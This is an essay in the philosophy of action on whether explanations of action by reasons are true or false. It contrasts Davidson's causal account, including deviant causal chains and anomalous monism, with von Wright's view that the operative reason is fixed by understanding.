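# Are explanations of action by reasons true or false, and what connects a reason to an action?

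## What it would take for a reason explanation to be true

People often explain what someone did by giving her reason for doing it. Suppose a woman leaves a concert at the interval. The music bored her, her last train home goes at ten, and she told the babysitter she would be back by half past ten. She had all three things in mind at the time, and any one of them would make sense of her leaving. A friend says she left because she was bored. The friend has presented one of the three considerations as the reason, and it is not obvious what this adds to saying that she left and that she was bored.

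A reason explanation cites the agent's own reason for an action, the agent being the person who acts. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, describes a lively debate from the 1950s through the 1970s between philosophers who held that reasons are causes of actions and those who denied it. The causal view largely prevailed, mainly because of a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, though it always had dissenters. A more basic question is whether reason explanations are true or false at all and, if they are, what makes the true ones true.

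### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

Some reasons count in favour of an action but have nothing to do with why the agent did it. Suppose that the woman's son has come down with a fever and her phone is off. His fever is a good reason for her to go home, but she doesn't know about it, so it can't explain why she left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Whether there was a good reason for the tax is a separate question from what the government's reason was, although the same consideration can answer both.

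The boredom, the train and the promise differ from the fever because the woman was aware of them and, from her own point of view, they counted in favor of leaving. A candidate reason is any reason the agent had for an action, whether or not she acted on it, and the operative reason is the one she acted on. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1985), in *Of Human Freedom*, draws the same line between "existing" and "efficacious" reasons, and points out that an existing reason can serve as an excuse even when it is no part of the explanation. If the woman left out of boredom, she can still tell the cellist about her train without saying anything false. Davidson's challenge, which starts from cases like this, is that any theory must say what separates operative reasons from merely candidate ones.

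She may have acted for several reasons, some of which moved her more than others, so "the" reason is a simplification. Von Wright calls an action over-determined when one of the reasons would have been enough without the rest. But the puzzle about what makes a reason operative is the same whether she acted for one reason or several.

An explanation that uses "because" can also be true only if what follows "because" is true. "She left because her last train went at ten" requires both that she left and that the train went at ten. Philosophers call a form of words factive when it can be true only if what it cites is so. If the railway had moved the last train to midnight without her noticing, the friend would have to say instead that she left "because she thought her last train went at ten". Shakespeare's Othello is the standard case. He kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been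 unfaithful, and most philosophers would not say that he killed her because she had been unfaithful. Jonathan Dancy once held that such an explanation could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he has since changed his view. He now holds that the action is explained by the fact that the agent did it for the reason in question, and that the reason itself need not be so. Fogal observes in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons* that not every way of giving a reason is factive in this respect. "Her reason for leaving was to catch the last train", for example, can be true even if she missed it.

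A reason explanation can therefore fail because the action never took place, or because what it cites was not the case. The friend's remark doesn't fail in either way, since the woman did leave and she was bored. If the friend is wrong, she is wrong that the woman left because she was bored, and this is the kind of error that causes the philosophical trouble.

### Illness, habit and nerve signals

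Many good explanations of what people do are not reason explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jess, who goes to the hospital. She always goes on Tuesdays, she is a dutiful daughter, and her father is in intensive care. All three facts help an outsider make sense of the visit, but only her father's condition is something Jess weighed in favour of going.

Von Wright distinguishes two further types of explanation, medical and sociological. Medical explanations trace an action, or a failure to act, to a diagnosed illness. Sociological explanations cite factors such as education or economic status to show why someone can or cannot do certain things. Both types usually rest on a theory about human beings or society and tend to serve a practical aim, such as curing the patient or removing the hindrance. By contrast, von Wright thinks we ask for people's reasons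 mostly because we want to judge them. For example, whether the woman was rude to walk out depends a good deal on why she did it.

Nerve signals are harder to interpret, because they are present whether or not the agent has a reason. Von Wright's example is a scream at the sight of a bull. Someone who screams to call for help has a reason and could have kept quiet. A scream of pure fright is more like a reflex, and to explain it we look for a cause in what stimulated the body. Muscles and nerves are active in both cases, as they were when the woman walked to the exit, so a complete account of her nervous system would not by itself show that she had no reason for going. Without further argument, it would not show which of her reasons she acted on either.

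### Truth in a thin and a thick sense

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. A sentence can be truth-apt in an undemanding sense or a demanding one, and writers on reason explanations do not always make clear which they mean.

The thin, or undemanding, sense comes from Crispin Wright's *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001). On his view, a sentence can be true or false if it has the surface features of an assertion. We can assert, deny, doubt or fear that the woman left because she was bored. We can also put the claim inside a longer sentence, such as "If she left because she was bored, she won't want a ticket for the next one." An order such as "Close the door" can't follow "if" in this way. Reason explanations pass these tests easily, at least when they concern another person or the past.

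Thin truth is less empty than this makes it sound. Wright starts from a schema that hardly anyone disputes:

It is true that P if and only if P.

Given that any claim fit to be true has a negation that is also fit to be true, it follows that

It is true that not-P if and only if it is not true that P.

If we replace "it is true" with "there is warrant for asserting", the new version implies that whenever we have no warrant for asserting that the woman left out of boredom, we have warrant for asserting that she did not. But the man in the next seat, who had never met her, has no warrant for either assertion. So truth and warrant are different standards, even for a claim that is true only in the thin sense, and the friend's explanation might be untrue even if the grounds for it are excellent.

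Thin truth leaves open what the truth of a claim consists in, and Wright thinks the answer may vary by subject. For some subjects, it may be a match with facts that hold whatever we think. For others, it may be what he calls superassertibility, which a claim has, roughly, if its warrant would survive any improvement in our information. Insisting that true explanations "correspond to reality" does not settle the matter. Wright counts that phrase among the platitudes that govern all talk of truth, so both sides can use it.

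The thick sense adds a requirement about truth-makers, the things in the world that make true statements true. A reason explanation is truth-apt in the thick sense if its truth depends on a fact that is independent of anyone's understanding of the action. That fact can still involve the woman's mind, since her boredom is a mental state. But her having acted on the boredom must not consist in somebody, herself included, making sense of her leaving in that way.

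Wright (2022), in *Deflating inflationism*, lists four questions that bear on whether a subject matter is independent of our thought about it. Applied to the concert, they are roughly these. If two friends disagree about why she left, must one of them have missed something or reasoned badly, or could neither be at fault? Does the fact that she left out of boredom help explain other things, such as why she let her season ticket lapse? Would the best-placed judge be right because he had detected her reason, or would his verdict determine what her reason was? And could there be an answer that no evidence anyone could obtain would reveal?

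The answers to these questions can differ for the same subject matter. Wright notes that colours explain a lot in botany and in the study of insect behaviour, yet there is a case for saying that the best opinion about a thing's colour is bound to be correct. The idea that our judgments answer to facts "not of our making" also does not seem to require those facts to go beyond the evidence, as Wright (2012) remarks. For reason explanations, the question about the best-placed judge matters most, because it is closest to the question of whether, in understanding an action, we discover its connection to a reason or supply that connection ourselves.

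### Three positions

Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, defends the view that a person who gives her own reason for acting is not asserting any connection between the reason and the action. Suppose the woman says at the interval, "I'm going because my train leaves at ten." On Freitag's account, she expresses an intention to go and a belief about the train, and she expresses the intention as resting on the belief. She makes no claim about what explains her behaviour. Her belief about the train may be false, but she has not reported a link that could be false as well. Freitag applies this view only to people giving their own reasons in the present tense, and treats the friend's remark, made about someone else and afterwards, as a real report. If Freitag is right, we can't rely on grammar alone to tell whether someone is asserting an explanation, because "I'm going because my train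 leaves at ten" looks like any other assertion of one.

Von Wright accepts that reason explanations are assertions but denies that any independent fact makes them true. He holds that their truth has no basis beyond the understanding of the action in the light of its reasons. Someone who agrees that there is no independent fact could instead conclude that all reason explanations are false, because they purport to report something that does not exist. Avoiding this conclusion requires another account of what their truth consists in, and that account must allow for some explanations to be false. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, presses this last point against an older tradition, associated with R. G. Collingwood and Ludwig Wittgenstein, that treated explaining an action as giving it a meaning. On such accounts, it is unclear whether an explanation could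 be false rather than merely useless.

Another view is that reason explanations are assertions, and that an independent fact makes the true ones true. Those who hold this view disagree about what the fact is. Davidson took it to be causal, while Fritts takes it to be the action's place within some larger activity of the agent's. On Kietzmann's reading, G. E. M. Anscombe takes it to be the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing and why. Her proposal is hard to classify because such knowledge doesn't depend on how observers interpret the action, but is hardly independent of the agent's own understanding.

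### Knowing and understanding

To know that something is so, a person must at least be right about it, and not by luck. "Know" is factive, so nobody knows that the last train goes at ten if it goes at midnight. Understanding means seeing how things are connected. It comes in degrees, and a person can know each of the facts and still lack it. The friend may know that the woman left, that she was bored, that she had a train to catch and that she had made a promise, and still wonder why she went.

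We can describe what the friend lacks either as one more piece of knowledge, that the boredom was operative and the train was not, or as an arrangement of what the friend already knows. Von Wright describes a change of the second sort, in which an agent comes to explain her own past action differently. He says that no new facts about her reasons have come to light; "facts already there are connected (arranged, articulated) in a new way."

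Fogal draws a related contrast between two notions of explanation. In the pragmatic sense, an explanation answers a why-question, and its success depends partly on what the person asking already knows and cares about. In the objective sense, an explanation consists of relations between facts in the world, regardless of who is asking. The two notions are compatible, since good pragmatic explanations often capture some of the objective relations. But an answer can satisfy the person who asked and still misrepresent what produced the action, provided there are objective relations to misrepresent.

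If there is no independent fact about which reason was operative, the difference between knowing and understanding becomes important. We could still know what the agent did and which reasons she had. Von Wright takes it for granted that a reason explanation presupposes such facts, so an explanation that cites the son's fever is mistaken on his view as on any other. People could also still say "I know why she left" and call the explanation true, but they could not account for this knowledge as the discovery of a connection that existed before anyone understood the action. One understanding of her leaving might still be better than another, but not because it matched such a connection. Von Wright looks to how well an explanation fits the rest of what is true about the person.

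The woman may ask herself the question on the train home. If there is a fact of the thick kind about the link between her reason and her action, her question already has an answer, and she can sincerely get it wrong. If there is no such fact, she has the boredom, the timetable, the promise and whatever else she knows about herself to go on, and she can't have missed a further fact about the link, because there isn't one.

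## The man who exercised to lose weight: reasons as causes

If the woman on the train can be wrong about why she left the concert, there must be a fact about why she left. Donald Davidson thought this fact was about cause and effect, much as it is when we say that a house burned down because of a short circuit. On this view, which philosophers call causalism, reasons explain actions by causing them. Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" revived the view and is the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

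In Davidson's one-line example, a man exercised, and he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it. Suppose he had that desire and belief but went to the gym only to avoid his visiting brother-in-law. The sentence about his weight is still true, but it becomes false if we replace the first "and" with "because". Davidson wanted to know what that replacement adds.

Davidson set two conditions on acting for a reason. The first is that the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together a "primary reason". The attitude can be a moral principle or a passing urge, and need not be a considered judgment. Davidson imagines a man who all his life has a yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing.

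The fit also depends on how we describe the action. Suppose a man flips a switch. In doing so he turns on the light and unknowingly warns a prowler that someone is home. On Davidson's view he has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not explain why he warned the prowler, even though that was the same action.

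The man at the gym has two candidate reasons that meet Davidson's first condition, one concerning his weight and the other his brother-in-law. Davidson's second condition, "A primary reason for an action is its cause," is meant to pick out the one he acted on.

### The view that Davidson opposed

Most philosophers since Descartes had explained actions as bodily movements caused by acts of will. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action: Wittgensteinian and Davidsonian Perspectives*, credits Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle with refuting the idea of such acts. By the early 1960s their followers also denied that reasons were causes of any kind. Many of them published in a series of short volumes that Davidson later called "small red books". As Sandis (2015) points out in *One Fell Swoop*, these writers disagreed about a good deal, but many held that a reason is connected to an action by meaning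 or logic.

One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm. The movement may puzzle us until we learn that he is signalling a turn and see it as part of a familiar practice among drivers. Peter Winch, another author in the series, compared acting on a reason to following a rule, so we have to understand the norms of a person's society to understand their reasons. Neither account requires us to look for an inner event that made the arm go up.

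Davidson accepted much of this, including that when we learn someone's reason we redescribe what he did, and that the new description gives the action a place in a pattern. But he thought the pattern left out why the person acted. The driver might be coming up to his turn and know that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend on the pavement. He would not be signalling, even though the road and the rules of driving are the same and "signalling" would make excellent sense of the movement.

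Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who influenced Davidson, had made the same point about historians, who may show that an action was the reasonable thing to do in the circumstances without showing why the person did it. This is why critics said that the earlier view did not allow for an explanation to be false. If finding a reason that makes sense of an action is enough to explain it, both explanations of the evening at the gym succeed, and nothing in the view could make either false.

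The criticism applies only to explanations that cite a reason the man had but did not act on. Wittgenstein's followers could reject an explanation that cited a reason he did not have, such as a wish to train for a marathon when he had never thought of doing so. Sandis, who wants to rescue a good deal from the red books, regards it as indisputable that a reason can make an action intelligible without explaining it. He mentions one reply, to which Melden was sympathetic, that the operative reason is the one the agent chose to act on. This may well be true, but it comes close to restating the problem, because we would still want to know what it is for the man to choose to go to the gym for one reason when he has two.

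### The argument, step by step

Kietzmann describes Davidson's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, an argument that we should accept a claim because it explains something better than its rivals do. Davidson's argument applies to the man at the gym as follows.

1. The man exercised, wanted to lose weight, and thought that exercise would help.
2. All of this could be true even if he did not exercise because he wanted to lose weight.
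3. So if he did exercise because he wanted to lose weight, something more must be true of him.
4. That his wish and belief caused him to exercise would account for the difference.
5. Nobody has an alternative that accounts for it as well.
6. So his wish and belief probably caused him to exercise.

The first three steps are hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, as Davidson acknowledged when he recommended the causal account "failing a satisfactory alternative". Anscombe and von Wright both proposed non-causal answers, and if either is as good as Davidson's, the conclusion does not follow.

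Davidson added some support for the fourth step in a later essay on Hempel. People do only a tiny fraction of the things they have some reason to do. He gave the example of adultery, which people desire far more often than they commit. Knowing only that a person has a reason to do something therefore gives us very poor grounds for expecting him to do it. Yet once he has done it, the reason can explain it very well. Davidson suggests that we find the explanation good because we take the reason to have caused the action in this particular case, not because people with such reasons usually act on them.

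If the argument works, reason explanations are truth-apt in the thick sense. A causal connection makes such an explanation true, and that connection existed on the evening in question whether or not anyone later made sense of what the man did. The agent himself can therefore be mistaken about it. Davidson imagines someone who says he is poisoning Charles to save him pain. The poisoner does want that, but he also wants Charles out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive made him do it.

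Such mistakes raise the question of how people can know the causes of their actions in the ordinary case, when they say why they are doing something without consulting any evidence. Davidson replied that we sometimes recognise a causal connection without having gathered instances of it, so a reason can be a cause even if we know it without evidence. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that this does not help us understand how we have such knowledge. That seems right, since Davidson showed that the objection was inconclusive but did not explain how a person knows which of his own desires moved him.

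### One event, many descriptions

Before 1963 the best-known objection to causalism was the logical connection argument. Sandis notes that work by Wittgenstein and Ryle inspired it, but that its most famous proponent was Melden. Melden took one premise from David Hume, who taught that a cause and its effect are distinct, so we can understand either without the other. Someone could know all about striking a match without knowing that matches light. But we cannot say which act of will someone performed without saying what he willed to do. The act of will that is supposed to raise the driver's arm is the willing of just that movement. So, Melden argued, the act of will and the movement are connected by logic and cannot be cause and effect. The same reasoning would apply to the man's wish to exercise and his exercising.

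Davidson's first reply is that reasons and actions are distinct enough for one to cause the other. A man can want to turn on the light and never do it. We often describe an action in terms of the reason for it, but we also describe other events in terms of their causes. If we learn that someone's injury is a burn, we learn something about what caused it, but the heat and the injury are still distinct.

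His second reply is that two events can be cause and effect even when some descriptions of them are logically connected. Suppose that a short circuit caused a fire. Then "the short circuit" and "the cause of the fire" refer to the same event, so we can swap one phrase for the other and get "The cause of the fire caused the fire". This sentence is true as a matter of logic, at least given that the fire had a cause. The short circuit still caused the fire, because causation holds between the events themselves, however we describe them, while logical connections depend on the descriptions.

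This defeats Melden's version of the argument, but Glock thinks a more modest version survives. If a man says he wants to exercise, has the time and the means, and never tries, this counts against his wanting to because of what "want" means. We do not talk about short circuits and fires in this way. But this is a difference in how we talk about reasons, and a causalist can accept it. Glock also notes that Wittgenstein never put forward the logical connection argument, and that his own account of logical connections implies that it is a fallacy. Even von Wright, who believed its supporters were substantially right, was not sure that anyone had stated it convincingly.

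A related objection came from H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who had argued that ordinary causal claims imply a generalisation, whereas "he did it because she threatened him" does not imply that he would do the same again. Davidson answered that few causal claims come with a law that anyone could state. If we see a rock hit a window and the window break, we can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He thought a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description.

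To show how remote these descriptions might be, he supposed that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be silly to look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. He thought it only slightly less silly to look for a law relating hurricanes to catastrophes, because a precise law would use the terms of physics. Similarly, the law that connects a man's reason with his action need not mention reasons or actions.

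### Causal relations and causal explanations

The newspaper example depends on the distinction between causal relations and causal explanations, which Davidson worked out more fully in 1967. A causal relation holds between two events however we describe them, so it is true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13. But this wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked why the catastrophe happened, because a causal explanation has to describe the cause in a way that helps us understand the effect.

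Some uses of "cause" make sense only as explanations. One of Davidson's examples is the claim that the suddenness of a bolt's failure, not the mere fact that it failed, caused a collapse. The bolt failed only once, and suddenly, so if the claim were about a relation between events, it would imply that the same event both did and did not cause the collapse. Davidson therefore suggests that "caused" in such sentences means "causally explains".

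The man at the gym may have wanted to lose weight since January. His wanting is a state, not an event that occurred on the evening he went. Kietzmann therefore reads Davidson's second condition, that a reason is the cause of an action, as a claim about explanation. The wish explains the exercise in roughly the way that a sugar cube's solubility explains why it dissolved in the coffee. An event must also have set things off, as when someone put the sugar in the cup. For the man, it might have been noticing that his belt was tight. Davidson held that some such event occurs even when we have no idea what it was. Kietzmann replies that we have no reason to believe this about every action unless we already accept Davidson's argument.

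Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates the claim that reason explanations are causal explanations from the claim that the reason itself is a mental state or event that causes the action. Some causalists accept only the first. They reject the second partly because our reasons often don't seem to be mental. If someone waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, the consideration in favour of waiting is a fact about water. She has to be aware of that fact to act on it, but it does not follow that her awareness is her reason.

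These philosophers need another account of what makes the "because" causal. Alvarez mentions the proposal that we learn from a reason explanation what would have happened otherwise. If the man had not wanted to lose weight, he would have stayed at home. But this can give the wrong result when used to test which reason someone acted on. Suppose the man went to the gym to lose weight, but would have gone anyway to get away from his visiting brother-in-law. His wish to lose weight was still his reason for going, even though he would have gone without it. Davidson himself noted in a 1973 paper that a person can act on his own desires when something else would have made him do the same thing without them.

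### The climber who let go

Davidson himself raised the most famous difficulty for causalism, also in the 1973 paper "Freedom to Act". A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls.

The climber had a fitting desire and belief, and together they caused him to loosen his hold, so he meets both of Davidson's conditions. But he did not let go intentionally, or in order to be rid of the weight. Someone who gave the wish as his reason would therefore be wrong, even though the wish did help cause him to let go. Melden had objected that if desires caused our movements, each of us would be a "helpless victim" of what went on inside us. Davidson saw no reason to think that causes make us victims in general, but the description fits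 the climber fairly well.

Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, because the reason leads to the action in the wrong way. In some of them, the odd step happens outside the agent. Daniel Bennett imagined a man who shoots at someone, misses, and startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman does cause the man's death, but not in the way he meant to. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. Bennett's case fails this condition because the gunman expected the bullet to kill the man.

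This may solve the case of the pigs, although Davidson was not certain that it did. It doesn't solve the climber's case, because there the causal chain goes wrong before his hand moves. We also can't repair the account by requiring the first desire to cause a desire to loosen his hold, which then causes him to loosen it. The first desire might produce the second in some freakish way, and the second might unnerve him just as the first did. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way was.

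He later gave a reason for the despair. The right causal route from a reason to an action includes something like a course of reasoning, in which a person weighs conflicting desires and evidence and comes to a decision. To describe that reasoning, we would have to say what makes one consideration a good reason for another, which requires more than the ideas of belief, desire and cause with which the account began.

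Speaks outlines two ways a causalist might respond. The more ambitious is to say what the right way is, treating simple and complex actions differently. With a simple action, such as opening one's hand, the desire and belief must keep guiding the movement throughout. With a complex one, such as killing a man by shooting him, events must also follow the agent's plan. This gives the right answer about the climber. His thought caused the slip but did not guide it, since he would not have shaken the rope free if it had caught on his glove.

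Whether this is a definition depends on what "guidance" means. If it means that the agent adjusts his movements in order to get what he wants, the definition already contains the idea of acting for a reason. If it means only that the desire keeps causing small corrections, the definition leaves open whether the desire caused each correction in the right way, though that question may have an answer.

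The modest response is that philosophers need not spell out what it takes for a reason to cause an action in the right way. We see a cup only if the cup causes our visual experience in the right way, and most people are happy to leave the details to those who study eyes and brains. Perhaps the same goes for reasons. Speaks asks whether this would leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. This is a fair question, since Davidson had complained that they could not explain their "because" without causes.

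The climber example shows that a causal connection is not enough, but one may still be necessary. If the man's wish to lose weight played no part in getting him to the gym, causalists can still explain why it is false that he went because of it, which Melden's description of the driver could not do. They cannot yet fully explain the difference between an operative reason and a candidate one. Their account rules out reasons that had no influence, but for the rest it still relies on our recognising when a person acted on a reason and when it merely had an effect on him.

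### Does the reason do any work as a reason?

The other main difficulty comes from Davidson's view of laws. In "Mental Events", first published in 1970, he defended three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
- There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain events described in mental terms.

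He defends the last of these by arguing that we cannot credit people with beliefs and desires one at a time. We have to find a pattern in them that is on the whole consistent and rational, and physics has no counterpart to this requirement. Our generalisations about what people do are also hard to make more precise. A man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the chance and no other desire overrides it, but we often can't tell whether one will until we see what he does.

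The three principles look inconsistent. If the man's noticing his tight belt caused him to set off for the gym, a strict law must cover the two events, yet there are no strict laws about noticing. Davidson's solution was that each mental event is also a physical event. The noticing was an event in the man's body, and the law applies to it when it is described in physical terms. He called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one set of events, and anomalous because no strict laws apply to those events when they are described in mental terms.

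The newspaper example now raises a problem for him. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but the fact that it was reported on page 5 had nothing to do with the damage. If the laws apply to the man's mental events only through their physical features, the mental features can seem as irrelevant as the page number. The event of thinking about his weight would still have caused him to go to the gym, but the fact that the thought was about his weight would have made no difference. That is hard to accept, since the explanation was supposed to be that he went because of what he wanted.

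A simpler form of the worry does not affect Davidson's theory. If physical causes completely explain what the man's body did, his beliefs and desires may seem to have no causal role. Alvarez quotes Davis, who states this objection and adds that it is serious for theories that treat mental states as independent of physical ones. Davidson holds that the mental event and the physical event are the same event, so they cannot be competing causes.

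He could reply to the worry about features that causal relations hold between events no matter how we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which feature did the causing. But the example of the bolt shows that this reply is not enough. The fact that the bolt gave way suddenly was relevant to the collapse in a way that its manufacturer's name was not. Causal explanation is partly a matter of which features are relevant, and a reason explanation is supposed to be a causal explanation.

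Davidson also held that mental features depend on physical ones, so two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. In this they are unlike the page number, because the hurricane could have done the same damage if no newspaper had reported it. If the man had been thinking about something else, his brain would have been different too, and perhaps he would have stayed at home. But this dependence is not enough to show that mental features help cause the action. In a fixed light, the shadow of a thrown stone cannot change shape unless the stone moves or changes, yet the shadow plays no part in breaking the window.

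A causalist's best reply is probably that the objection would also rule out ordinary causal explanations. Strict laws do not mention hurricanes either, yet we accept that houses were flattened because a hurricane hit them. Rough generalisations about hurricanes are good enough for causal explanation. We also have rough generalisations about people, for example that those who want to lose weight and believe that exercise helps are more likely to take it up. If these are good enough too, the man's wish can be causally relevant as a wish.

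The reply creates a difficulty for Davidson's own question. People who dislike a brother-in-law also tend to go out when he visits, so the rough generalisations support both explanations of the evening at the gym. To decide between them, Davidson has to rely on the causal relation between particular events, and the strict laws behind that relation apply to those events only as physical events. In practice, the man's friends would decide by asking him and considering what else they know about him, not by examining his brain. This is one reason some philosophers have argued that causes play no part in how we identify a person's reasons.

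## The declined invitation: understanding as the connection

Von Wright was one of these philosophers. In *Of Human Freedom*, his Tanner Lectures in Helsinki in May 1984, he describes a man who declines an invitation to a party, saying that he has another engagement. The engagement is real and is a perfectly good excuse. But the party would also have bored him, he is shy and hates being among so many people, and he might have met someone there whom he intensely dislikes and even fears.

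Any of these four considerations would make sense of his refusal, but he mentioned only the engagement. He may hardly have thought about the others, since he had a valid excuse. In the gym example, we supposed that one reason had moved the man and the other had not. Von Wright's example leaves open which reasons moved the man, and this may not be clear even to him.

If it never occurred to him that he might meet this person, his fear was not among his reasons at the time and cannot explain why he declined. But he knew that the person was a great friend of the hosts and often visited them. Must he then have known, "subconsciously", that they were likely to meet? "Who is to tell?" von Wright asks. So we can be unsure which candidate reasons someone had, even before we ask which of them he acted on.

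Von Wright retold the story that November in a lecture he gave at three Austrian universities, replacing the party with a lunch. Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela (1997) published the lecture in English in *Contemporary Action Theory* as "Explanation and Understanding of Actions". In it, he calls the engagement an external reason, because it comes from rules of good conduct that the man shares with his hosts. The other reasons are internal, and each consists of something the man wants, such as to avoid an awkward meeting, and a belief that declining will achieve it. All the reasons and motives for and against an action make up its "motivational background". Von Wright thought that philosophers of action had generally ignored how complex this background can be, although psychologists had long known about it.

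### The facts of the case

To explain the refusal fully, we have to know what the man did, which reasons he had, and which of them he acted for. Von Wright counts the first two as "the facts of the case". An "understanding explanation", his name for an explanation that cites reasons, presupposes these facts.

Establishing the facts about actions and reasons can take some work. In the Austrian lecture, von Wright imagines a person turning a key in a cabinet lock. He may be opening the cabinet, testing whether the lock works, or finding out which of his keys fits it. His hand moves the same way in each case, so we can't tell what he is doing until we know what he intends. Once we know that, we have already begun to explain his action. Usually we ask him. Otherwise we might watch whether he takes something out of the cabinet, or recall that he was looking for something a minute ago. The facts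 about actions and reasons therefore involve interpretation, but we can still be plainly mistaken about them, as when someone takes an aimless movement of the arm for a signal. Von Wright thinks most misunderstandings of actions are mistakes of this kind, in which we misidentify the action or credit the person with a reason he never had.

Suppose we have made no such mistake about the party. We know that the man declined, and that the engagement, the boredom, the shyness and the fear were all among his reasons. What makes one of them operative? Von Wright warns that his answer may shock his audience: "The efficacious reasons are those in the light of which we explain the action." He adds that the truth of the explanation "has no basis in facts other than the understanding itself".

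Von Wright means that when someone sees the refusal in the light of the man's fear, this connects the refusal with the fear, and that no further fact, causal or otherwise, had already connected them. This goes beyond the claim that we find out a person's operative reason by trying to understand him, which Davidson could accept. The stars of a constellation offer a rough comparison. Each star is where it is whatever anyone thinks, and an astronomer can get its position wrong, but the seven stars of the Plough are grouped together, without their neighbours, only because people saw a plough there.

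### Nothing under the veil

Von Wright defends this with a case in which the man changes his mind about why he stayed away. A friend doubts his story about the engagement and talks it over with him. The man eventually admits that he stayed away because he suspected that the person he fears would be there. He could easily have moved the engagement, and he now regards it as a mere pretence. Nobody doubts that he means this, and he was not simply lying when he gave the engagement as his reason.

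Von Wright points out that we are speaking largely in metaphor when we say that the truth was there all along, that the man had hidden it from himself, and that he now sees it. He doesn't object to the metaphors themselves, but he thinks they tempt us to build theories about hidden layers of the mind. The man knew about his fear and knew who visited the house, but he had not seen the connection between the fear and his refusal. According to von Wright, establishing that connection is the same as understanding the refusal as having been made out of fear, and the man had not yet understood it that way. So "under the veil there was in fact nothing to be seen". Von Wright makes an exception for someone who openly lies about his reasons, because such a man had made the connection from the start and merely kept it from others.

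This assumes too much to work as an argument against Davidson. Anyone who thinks the fear caused the refusal will say there was a causal connection under the veil, and will not accept that to establish a connection is to understand the action in a certain way. The case of the changed mind clarifies von Wright's thesis but gives a causalist no reason to believe it.

Von Wright makes a stronger point when he suggests that we sometimes can't tell why someone acted because the motives themselves are confused. We tend to assume instead that the answer is there and we lack the means to find it. In the confused cases, the opaqueness is "ontic", a feature of the person's mind, and not only "epistemic", a limit on what we can know about it. When we explain such an action, we create an order that was not there before. This seems true of many small decisions. A man who glances at his diary, feels relieved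 and writes a polite note may never have settled on one reason. But this establishes von Wright's conclusion only for cases of confusion, whereas his thesis covers every action done for a reason.

### Looking for the real reason

A causalist might say that the missing connection lies in the man's nervous system. In the Austrian lecture, von Wright supposes that scientists have linked a type of neural event to acting for a particular reason, and that their hypothesis has passed every test. Such events would be a reliable sign that a person had acted for that reason. Von Wright allows that in rare cases, when the usual evidence is not enough, they might decide the question. But their weight would depend on how well they agreed with the rest of the evidence, which includes what the man says, how he behaved before and afterwards, and how he grew up.

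Kietzmann quotes a later and more general version of this reply, from 1998, in which von Wright argues that the causal hypothesis about a movement depends on our already having accepted the rational explanation of it. To discover what happens in the brains of people who decline invitations out of fear, researchers would first have to identify such people, which they could do only by understanding them in the ordinary way. So the neural finding can't guarantee the ordinary explanation. Von Wright is right about the order in which we would learn these things, but it doesn't follow that the ordinary explanation is more basic in every respect. For example, people first had to rely on their sense of warm and cold to make thermometers, and they now use thermometers to correct that sense.

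Kietzmann thinks von Wright's best argument is a simpler one, that causes are superfluous. Engineers who want to know which of several factors brought down a bridge look for the one that caused the collapse. But to understand why someone declined an invitation, we try to tell a coherent and true story about him that the refusal fits into and that he can accept. We don't check whether some event in him also caused the refusal. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own theory of how we interpret other people works in much the same way and doesn't use causes either.

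A causalist can grant all this and reply that it concerns only how we identify the operative reason, which may still be a cause. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what von Wright was trying to do. Ahlskog (2023), in *Philosophy and the real reasons for action*, argues that von Wright and the causalists had different views of the task of philosophy. The causalists asked the ontological question of what kind of item in the world the real reason for an action is, whereas von Wright asked the conceptual question of what we are looking for when we look for someone's real reason. Ahlskog uses this difference to dispute the usual history, in which philosophers justifiably turned to causalism because its opponents had failed to meet Davidson's challenge.

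This reading explains well why von Wright spends so long on how a friend might doubt, test and revise an explanation. If we describe everything that would lead people to accept an explanation or give it up, we have largely said what they were looking for. The hosts who wonder about the man's excuse are not wondering about his nerves. But the reading fits von Wright's denials less well. When he says there was nothing under the veil, he is making a claim about what existed before the man changed his mind, and an inquiry into what people look for could leave open whether there is also something else to find. To rule that out, von Wright needs the further assumption that there is nothing more to a reason's being operative than what we would accept as showing that it was. Causalists reject this assumption.

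Ahlskog also attributes to von Wright the view that reasons are facts of the agent's situation rather than states of his mind, which would make them poor candidates for inner causes. The engagement is such a reason, since it exists whatever the man feels about it. His fear and shyness are harder to fit into this view, at least going by the 1984 lectures, where an internal reason consists of a want and a belief.

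### Whose understanding?

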